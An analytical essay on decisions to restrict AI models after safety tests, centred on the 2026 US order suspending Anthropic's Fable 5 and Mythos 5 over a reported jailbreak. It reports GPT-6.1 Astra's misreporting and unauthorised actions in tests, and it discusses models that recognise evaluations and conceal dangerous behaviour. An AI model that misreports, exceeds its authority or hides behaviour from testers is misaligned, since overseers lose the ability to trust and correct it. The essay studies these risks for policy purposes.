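The law rarely requires anyone to restrict a model because of a test result, so developers have chosen most restrictions themselves. The main exception is the US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models. Each decision can be assessed by what testers found, how well the finding predicted harm, who had to prove what, what the restriction's drawbacks were, and what people learned later.

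### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. The company published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Its main evidence was that the text was fluent. Nobody had shown that a shortage of fluent text was limiting propagandists, who could already pay people to write it.

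OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November. Two Brown University graduate students had released their own copy in August, built with about $50,000 worth of computing, so a longer delay would have achieved little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But when OpenAI published the full model, it reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the earlier versions. As Casado pointed out, the fears mostly did not come true afterwards either.

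OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing the full GPT-2 model is the clearest false alarm among the decisions considered here. The finding behind the delay was accurate, but the expected harm didn't follow, even once anyone could run the full model without safeguards. The mistake did fairly little damage, since few people depended on such models at the time and OpenAI used the nine months to study how well software could detect the model's writing.

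### Biology safeguards in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These include stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that the model was. In one of its trials, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The trial measured planning, which is a precursor to acquiring a weapon.

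OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the model as having "High" capability in biology while acknowledging it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies took on the burden of proof by adding safeguards when the evidence was inconclusive.

The safeguards seem to have had fairly small drawbacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a prototype of the filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Biologists with legitimate questions were presumably affected more than most users, but everyone could still use the models for other work.

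The laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit to novices but was too small to rule out a doubling of their success rate, so nobody knows whether these were false alarms. The decisions were reasonable anyway. Safeguards that cost $100 million a year and would halve the damage from a $100 billion attack would be worth having if the chance of such an attack were above 0.2% a year. These figures are invented, but the true cost would have to be many times higher before justifying the safeguards would require strong evidence.

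### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic imposed a heavier restriction in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic claimed the model had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that the company first gave access to 12 technology and financial firms through a programme called Project Glasswing, then to about 40 more software companies. The firms were meant to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them.

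The link to harm was much better supported than it had been for GPT-2. Criminals and governments already use unknown software flaws to break into computers, so a model that finds them quickly would be useful to attackers without any further breakthrough. It's less clear how much the model added to what other tools could already do. Dozens of security experts later wrote that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

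The restriction mainly disadvantaged organisations outside the programme, many of them abroad, that wanted to use the model to protect their own software. It also failed to block all unauthorised access. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) mentions that outsiders used information from a data breach to access the model in April.

Staged access is easier to judge later because some of its benefits are visible. Glasswing's members could count the flaws they fixed before anyone exploited them. This count would measure what defenders gained from early access, but it wouldn't identify which of those flaws attackers would have found with the model.

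### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted security partners. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's case for releasing Fable therefore depended heavily on whether these safeguards worked.

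Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and then described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. Amazon has declined to discuss the conversations, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the company had tested Fable on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

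The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed shortly after 5 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter explained how to apply for a licence but not why the restriction was necessary.

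The order did not formally forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals also lost access. The law professor Peter Swire told Scientific American that the government's real aim was to block use by everyone.

Accounts differ about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade the company. A source close to Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that set the deadline but gave no details of the threat. Anthropic evidently did not withdraw Fable voluntarily, but how much warning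 and information it had remains disputed. This matters because a company can't fix a problem without knowing what it is.

### What the government had evaluated

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed this kind of assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to examine Amazon's findings, and that the agency concluded that someone could remove Fable's safeguards.

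If these accounts are right, the government had more evidence than one company's report. But without the results, an outsider can't tell whether the evaluations showed that the jailbreak gave access to dangerous abilities or only that a jailbreak existed. Anthropic says CAISI has since tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and considers them extraordinarily strong. That would be surprising from the body whose assessment supposedly supported the order, although even a strong safeguard may be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model. The only source here for CAISI's opinion is Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in it.

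The government may have had reasons unrelated to the jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan, the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that would receive Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic's side says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. Tom's Hardware repeats a report that officials suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos, but Anthropic says the White House didn't raise this when they discussed the jailbreak. Critics, including Senator Mark Warner, wondered whether hostility towards Anthropic played a part.

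These other reasons could explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable's safeguards reveals very little about Mythos, whose users were already supposed to have fewer safeguards. But if officials were worried about who had Mythos, ending access for particular organisations would have been much narrower than suspending it for all of them.

### How much the bypass added

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that all eight models tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

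Outside reviewers mostly agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had advised on international export controls, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she was not a neutral reviewer, but dozens of other experts wrote that existing models could reproduce the results.

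This is good evidence that the behaviour in the report carried almost no marginal risk. A foreign hacker who lost access to Fable could have done the same thing with Kimi K2.7, which an American export order doesn't cover.

The government's best reply is that the jailbreak mattered because of what else it might unlock. Sacks argued that any bypass allowing someone to operate a cyberweapon is serious. An administration official told Axios that other models were not at Mythos's level, which would explain why the same weakness in them caused less concern. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily defeat Fable's safeguards, the risk could be of a size that prompts intervention against other technologies.

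The reply is sound in principle, because a test shows only the least that an attacker could achieve. But experts widely believe that every current model has some jailbreaks, so a tester is about as likely to find a narrow one in a safe model as in a dangerous one, which gives the finding a likelihood ratio close to 1. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, would be much stronger evidence of danger.

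On the day of Fable's release, the head of the UK AI Security Institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that his team had obtained malicious answers within hours and, after two more days, could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps. Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described every bypass disclosed to it as benign or minor and said that nobody had found a universal one. Both accounts could be true if the institute's results were no more useful to an attacker than a weaker model's answers, but the institute's wording suggests a more serious problem than Anthropic's.

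The institute's finding is probably the best public evidence in favour of the order. The finding was of progress towards a universal jailbreak, not a complete one, and it isn't clear whether American officials relied on it.

### What the suspension cost

The suspension lasted 18 days. Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", though many of them had probably never used it in the three days it had been available. Anthropic's other models remained available, which limited the loss. Security teams lost more than most users, because Anthropic had no equally good substitute for Mythos 5. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the experts who wrote to Lutnick complained that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders".

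A rough calculation shows how much the case for the suspension depended on the harm the jailbreak might have enabled. Suppose 20 million people used Fable regularly and each lost $1 a day by switching to a weaker model. An 18-day suspension would then cost them $360 million. On Anterola and colleagues' illustrative estimate of $68 billion a year, public access to hacking abilities like those of Mythos Preview would add about $3.4 billion of harm over the same period. If the jailbreak might have enabled all of this harm, and the suspension would have prevented it, the action threshold would be a probability of about 11%. If the jailbreak might have enabled only a tenth of the harm, the suspension would cost more than it prevented even if the danger were certain.

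The number of users and their losses are invented, and the calculation leaves out a rare attack much worse than average. But it suggests that the important question on 12 June was how far the jailbreak reached, and comparing Fable with weaker models would have been a quick way to start answering it. By that evening, Anthropic said it had already confirmed that GPT-5.5 and other models could do what the report described.

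### How the order ended

The government first restored Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use it again. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), described "significant progress" in the talks. The next day, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that several agencies considered Fable safe to release but that the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed.

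Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in return to search its models for security risks and fix them, to work on standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models before release, and began working with other companies on a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks.

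Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports user complaints that the restored model restricted more coding tasks and refused basic biology questions. The publication discloses that its publisher sits on Amazon's board.

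The new classifier may protect very little. It passes the requests it blocks to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If those results are right, an attacker would get much the same help from the weaker model. The classifier would still be useful if it also stopped the early steps of a more serious jailbreak, but Anthropic says it is aimed at the behaviour in the report.

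The government also accepted much less than it had reportedly demanded. According to press accounts during the dispute, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible at present. Applied consistently, that standard would have kept Fable and every comparable model off the market indefinitely. The government settled for a fix for one known technique and promises of cooperation, a standard that a developer can meet. If officials had set that standard at the start, Anthropic might have been able to meet it without a global suspension, although Sacks would answer that the company refused to try.

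Bove (2026) concludes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that restoring access largely returned the market to its state before the order. The threat of another order remains. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for sharing models before release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

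OpenAI decided in September 2026 to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's misreporting and unauthorised actions in tests, not because a safeguard had failed. Evidence of such tendencies is often weak, but the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier had given the company a real example of what could happen when its models exceeded their authority.

The decision also took nothing away from existing users, because OpenAI had never released the model to the public. Customers missed whatever improvements it would have brought, and OpenAI lost some revenue. These losses are probably much smaller than those from withdrawing a model that people have built into their work.

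Outsiders will probably never learn whether the unreleased version would have caused harm. If OpenAI releases a retrained version and nothing goes wrong, the reason could be that retraining removed the danger or that the original version was never dangerous.

### DeepSeek's conditions for public download

The Chinese developer DeepSeek became popular partly because it lets anyone download its models' weights. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy under which it may withhold the weights of its most capable future models. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek will assign each model one of three levels in each area.

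According to Inc. Russia, the levels work as follows:

| Level | How the model compares with others in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Behind the best open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | Level with or ahead of the best open models, but behind the best closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or ahead of the best closed models | A demonstrated safety margin |

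If DeepSeek can't show a margin for an L3 model, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities. It may still offer the model through its website. The policy requires testers to switch off safeguards that exist only on DeepSeek's own service, since people who download the weights won't have them.

The policy places the burden of proof on DeepSeek for L3 models, because the weights stay private if a result is inconclusive. This fits the argument for keeping options open, since the rule applies where mistakes are hardest to reverse and still allows a hosted release. But the company decides what margin is enough and need only document it internally. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes DeepSeek as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and emerging international discussion, which means that they are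 unvalidated.

The levels compare a model with its competitors, which is a reasonable first approximation of marginal risk. A model that is worse at hacking than anything people can already download probably adds little danger. However, if another developer publishes a dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model could move down a level without being any safer. Several developers following the same rule could gradually make freely available models more dangerous, each adding only a little.

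DeepSeek has not yet withheld any model under the policy, so nobody can judge how strictly the company will apply it. As written, the policy is a considerable change. A year earlier, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* had criticised the company for releasing its v3.2 model without publishing any safety tests.

### Which decisions were right

For most of these decisions, nobody can know whether the model would have caused harm without the restriction. That is a separate question from whether the restriction was reasonable at the time.

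| Decision | Would the model have caused the harm? | Was the restriction reasonable at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of GPT-2 | Probably not | Arguably, because it was brief and cheap |
| Biology safeguards, 2025 | Unknown | Yes, because they cost little compared with the possible harm |
| Limited release of Mythos Preview | Unknown | Probably, because the model could already find serious flaws |
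| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unknown | Not on the public evidence |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Probably, given the earlier break-in |
| DeepSeek's policy | No model withheld yet | Depends on how the company applies it |

The verdict on the Fable order is the most open to revision. The jailbreak in Amazon's report seems to have added almost nothing to what other models could do, and suspending both models worldwide was a severe response to it. Secret evidence of a wider jailbreak, or of Chinese access to Mythos, could change the verdict. The absence of a disaster after Fable's return has no bearing on it, because Fable came back with a new classifier and closer monitoring.

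Officials who act on small probabilities are also hard to judge by their results. Suppose they restrict every model they think has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. Even if their estimates are right, 95% of those models would have been harmless. If someone could observe what each model would have done, they would have to see 59 harmless models in a row before the officials' estimate implied that such a run had less than a 5% chance of happening.

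Researchers can still check the finding behind a restriction. Anthropic could give independent testers the original version of Fable's safeguards to test whether Amazon's technique, or the UK institute's, leads to attacks that weaker models can't carry out. If skilled attackers made a serious attempt and failed, the case for the order would be much weaker. Anthropic's description of the jailbreaks as minor would be hard to defend if they succeeded. CAISI has reportedly tested both sets of safeguards already, so it might answer much of this question by publishing its results without the details that would help an attacker.

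## Guarding against untestable triggers and captured decisions

An unnecessary restriction may be an honest mistake. Critics of restrictions based on precursors sometimes make a more serious charge, which has three parts:

1. No test result would persuade the people who want the restriction that the model is safe.
2. Officials have enough discretion to restrict one model and leave a similar one alone.
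3. The people behind the decision gain from it.

Claims that a trigger is untestable and claims that a decision was captured need separate evidence, because either problem can occur without the other. A company can write a testable trigger that hurts its rivals, and an official with nothing to gain can impose a rule that no model could satisfy.

### What a clean result should do

In the earlier invented example, 1% of models are dangerous, and a test finds the precursor in 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. A bad result raises the probability of danger to 3.9%, and a clean one lowers it to 0.25%. About 20.6% of models get a bad result. Weighting the two probabilities by how often each result occurs gives an average of 1%, the same as the probability before the test.

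If a bad test result would raise the estimated probability of harm, a clean one must lower it, because the possible estimates after the test, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the current estimate. Someone who expects to be more worried whatever the test finds should already be more worried before running it.

A decision-maker can still be right to restrict a model after either result, because a starting probability far above the action threshold may stay above it even after a clean result. But then the test isn't the reason for the restriction, and the decision-maker should defend the starting probability instead. The charge of unfalsifiability is fair when a decision-maker cites a bad result to justify a restriction but would have dismissed a clean one.

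The reported demand that nobody be able to bypass Fable 5's safeguards has a similar defect, because every current model's safeguards can probably be bypassed in some way. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports OpenAI's warning that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, a related attack. A government with this rule could therefore restrict any model it chose to examine.

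### Models that behave better during tests

There is sometimes good reason to distrust a clean result, because a dangerous model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models are probably better at this. According to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*, OpenAI observed after the break-in at Hugging Face that a model working for a long time can learn the limits of what an approval system checks.

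Suppose half the dangerous models that the test would have caught hide the behaviour. Among 10,000 models, the test now catches 40 of the 100 dangerous ones and misses 60. Another 7,920 safe models also pass, so the probability that a model with a clean result is dangerous is 60/7,980, or 0.75%. The table shows what happens if more of them hide:

| Share of otherwise detectable dangerous models that hide | Probability of danger after a bad result | Probability of danger after a clean result |
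|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 0.25% |
| Half | 2.0% | 0.75% |
| Three-quarters | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| All | 0% | 1.25% |

If half of dangerous models hide their capabilities, a pass is much less reassuring, but it still lowers the probability that a model is dangerous. If three-quarters hide them, the test is useless, because safe and dangerous models pass equally often. If even more do, a pass slightly raises the probability of danger and a fail lowers it. Anyone who argues that a pass shows a model is hiding something therefore can't also treat a fail as a reason to restrict it.

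Concealment can still change the decision. In the earlier example, staged access was worthwhile if the probability of harm was above about 0.83%. After a clean result, the probability is just below that figure if half the detectable dangerous models hide, and just above it if 60% do. Concealment can therefore be a good reason to keep a light restriction after a clean test, if there is evidence of how common concealment is.

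To look for that evidence, researchers can train a model to misbehave and hide it, then check whether the test detects the misbehaviour. They can compare a model's behaviour in an obvious test with its behaviour in a realistic one. They can also suppress the internal signals that accompany a model's recognition of a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and see whether it behaves worse. If none of these methods finds a difference, the suspicion of concealment should weaken. The warning becomes untestable again if the people making it wouldn't accept any such result as evidence against concealment.

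### Whether officials treat similar models alike

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks and tried them on each of four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

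By then, the American government had intervened against Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers whose models withstood the attacks. It had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and AI Central reports that the White House limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-vetted partners for 12 days after its launch. Techzine says OpenAI chose the delay itself, apparently because it feared similar treatment.

This looks like unequal treatment but doesn't prove it. FAR.AI tested Fable after Anthropic had added its new classifier, so the result is weak evidence about the version the government suspended. Officials also argued that other models were not at Mythos's level, which is a legitimate reason to treat models differently when the concern is hacking. To show that they had applied that standard consistently, officials would have to publish how they measured each model's abilities and what level justified intervention.

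Outsiders may find that harder to check in future. An executive order of 2 June gave American agencies 60 days to design a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models the government should review. In July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a system slowed, suspended or shut down if it is "judged capable of catastrophic harm", in AI Central's words. Unless officials explain how they judge that capability, two models with the same test results could receive different orders and nobody outside the government would know why.

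### What theories of capture predict

Regulatory capture means bending a rule or decision to serve a private or partisan interest. In the best-known account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry often seeks regulation because it can use the state's power to keep out competitors or weaken substitutes. A rule that greatly benefits a few companies may cost each member of the public very little. The companies have a strong reason to organise, while most of the people who pay have little reason even to find out about the rule.

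Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted strict limits because trucks competed with them, while farmers wanted to use heavier trucks. As he expected, limits tended to be looser in states where farmers owned more trucks and in states where railways mainly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete well.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, added in 1983 that commercial interests do best when they have moral allies. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them for religious reasons, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the legal shops were closed. In AI, people who fear a catastrophe could provide the moral case for restrictions that benefit large developers. A similar alliance can form against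 restrictions, for example between people who object to state power on principle and investors in AI companies.

Yandle's account explains why a law might pass, but doesn't show that the law is bad. The Baptists could be right about Sunday drinking even though the bootleggers profit from the ban. If a developer would gain from a restriction, that is a reason to check the developer's evidence more carefully and to look for evidence from people who wouldn't gain.

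### Accusations of capture and favouritism

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also mainly blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. The Decoder, in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and thought the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation and aligned his position with Vice President JD Vance's.

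Anthropic publicly supported California's SB 53, so its influence is a matter of record. We can infer very little about its motive from the lobbying alone, because a company would lobby for regulation whether it sincerely feared AI or wanted to burden its rivals.

The contents of the law are better evidence. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it would be a poor way to hold back startups. It could still help Anthropic against other large developers, because Anthropic already had the most detailed safety framework of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues scored and so probably had less to change.

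The federal order of June 2026 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic had captured its regulators, at least in Washington. Some people suspect that officials instead used the jailbreak as an excuse to punish a company they disliked. According to The Decoder, one official told Axios, "They screwed us." Officials complained that Anthropic had released Fable without waiting for a new government clearinghouse to review it, although the review was supposed to be voluntary. Sacks, who had accused the company of regulatory capture eight months earlier, publicly defended the order.

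These facts show hostility and contact between the people involved, but they don't show that the hostility caused the order. The commercial motives are also unclear. Amazon reported the jailbreak and sells competing models, but as one of Anthropic's largest investors it also stood to lose from a suspension. If the real grievance was that Anthropic had bypassed a voluntary review, the order was a penalty for disobedience, and the precursor evidence had little influence on the decision.

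In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, opposes giving a licensing body like the FDA the even broader power to approve each advanced model. He argues that no single body could understand AI's wide range of risks, that it would face political pressure from both the industry and its opponents, and that licensing would concentrate too much power over a basic technology. He would instead fund government testing, create a network of private organisations to verify companies' claims, and require companies to disclose serious risks.

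Ball's worry about concentrated power applies at least as strongly to the Fable order. A licensing body would normally have published criteria, whereas a few officials suspended two models by letter in one afternoon. Private verifiers would spread power more widely, but they could be captured too, especially if the developers they inspect choose and pay them.

### Company thresholds that changed

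Developers can also influence a decision by rewriting their own rules. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks. In February 2025, xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards, but by August it had dropped that promise and said only that it "may" give outside testers some unredacted documents. Google DeepMind's earlier framework set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerated AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The later version omits the number. It also lets the company justify releasing a model by arguing that the model adds little risk compared with competitors' models.

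Neither company gave clear reasons for these changes. Stelling and colleagues note that a company might improve its internal practices while simplifying its public document, and that some thresholds may have been badly chosen. Without an explanation, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is applying what it has learned or backsliding.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to cover fewer threats from insiders, about a week before it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. A self-interested company would loosen a rule just before it becomes expensive. But a company also learns most about a badly designed rule when it first has to follow it. Such timing is therefore modest evidence of a bad motive and a good reason to demand an explanation.

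Anthropic explained its largest change, which was to remove its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. The change came in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues contrast the company's extensive public reasoning with the silence of xAI and Google DeepMind. The explanation lets critics dispute Anthropic's reasons, but it doesn't restore the lost protection. A promise to pause gives little protection if the company can withdraw it shortly before it would apply.

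Companies state explicitly in their frameworks that competition can influence their decisions. For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards had already created the risk.

A change in the law can restore a risk category that a company has dropped, as happened with persuasion at OpenAI. The company's first framework, in December 2023, tracked the risk that models would change people's beliefs. OpenAI removed persuasion from the April 2025 version because it did not fit a framework for preventing the death or grave injury of thousands of people or damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026 OpenAI included a similar category, harmful manipulation, in a new document written to meet Californian and European requirements. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier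 of artificial intelligence* finds little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown in the meantime.

### Writing a trigger that can fail

A decision-maker can make a trigger harder to abuse by writing down four things before anyone sees the results. For a model that might help hackers, the trigger could be:

1. **Finding:** outside testers bypass the safeguards and get the model to complete at least three of ten set hacking tasks that no widely available model can complete.
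2. **Restriction:** the developer limits the model to vetted users until it blocks the bypass.
3. **Disconfirming result:** the restriction ends if a widely available model turns out to complete the same tasks, or if a second skilled team can't repeat the bypass.
4. **Expiry:** the restriction ends after 30 days unless new tests support renewing it.

The numbers are invented, but a trigger like this would have given officials something to check in June 2026. Amazon's finding would not have set it off, because weaker models could do everything described in the report.

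Company frameworks already contain if-then rules, which Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents partly as a trial run for regulation. These rules usually specify what would start a restriction. It is just as important to specify what result would count against the restriction, because otherwise it can outlast the evidence for it.

Writing the trigger early doesn't help if its author can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. One remedy is to publish every change with its reasons and apply looser versions only to models whose testing hasn't begun. The author can also leave a crucial term vague. "Widely available" could mean only models that anyone can download, or also those that a company sells under supervision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk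 Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

Published reasons let outsiders check a decision against the trigger. The letter that suspended Fable gave no reasons. Officials will sometimes have to keep details secret, but they can usually reveal which condition the model met and who tested it. A more common failure is a standard paragraph about national security that doesn't explain the decision because it could equally justify the opposite one.

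To apply a restriction equally, officials must run the same test on comparable models before restricting one of them. They could also ask reviewers to judge the findings with the developers' names removed. Reviewers will sometimes recognise the model anyway, and equal treatment can preserve a bad rule by extending it to everyone. But if a government would be unwilling to impose the same restriction on another company with the same result, it should reconsider the restriction.

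Outside review can fail because the reviewer isn't independent. The AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of model risks in December 2026 (Gray Swan, 2026). It pays for the tracker's evaluations itself, controls what it publishes, and has a policy on conflicts of interest. But it also tests models privately for AI developers, and it designed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which sells chips to those developers. Because of these relationships, a decision-maker should want a second source. The relationships don't make Gray Swan's results wrong, and publishing the underlying data helps others check them.

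A company can also limit what an independent reviewer examines or reveals. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but these would check only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. None of the 12 companies had promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

Researchers who find a problem on their own may have nowhere to report it. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic's new programme for Fable lets researchers warn other affected companies and publish after agreeing on the timing, but it covers only hacking and pays nothing.

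Even honest reviewers with full access may disagree, because there is no accepted method for modelling AI risk, as Jackson and colleagues point out. They recommend tiered disclosure, which gives some people more detail than others. A regulator could then see the dangerous parts of a test while the public sees the method and the conclusion.

An expiry date puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue a restriction, much as trade law requires governments to review provisional measures. It fails when renewal becomes routine. The main American export-control statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force by renewing a national emergency every year until Congress passed a new law in 2018. Requiring new evidence would make routine renewal harder. For an AI restriction, that could mean a new comparison with the models available at the time of renewal, since a comparison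 from the previous month may already be out of date.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

The dispute over Fable led to the most detailed attempt so far to write such a trigger. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help hackers, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
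- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The scores add up to a provisional level, unless the capability gain is zero. In that case scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use. This makes the scale testable: anyone who can produce the same result with an existing tool can refute a claim that the jailbreak is serious. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would be CJS-0.

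That verdict suits Anthropic very well, and the company wrote the scale after the dispute. But the scale could also produce a verdict against Anthropic. If the UK AI Security Institute had completed its universal jailbreak and used it to carry out attacks that weaker models couldn't, the jailbreak would have scored high on both capability gain and breadth.

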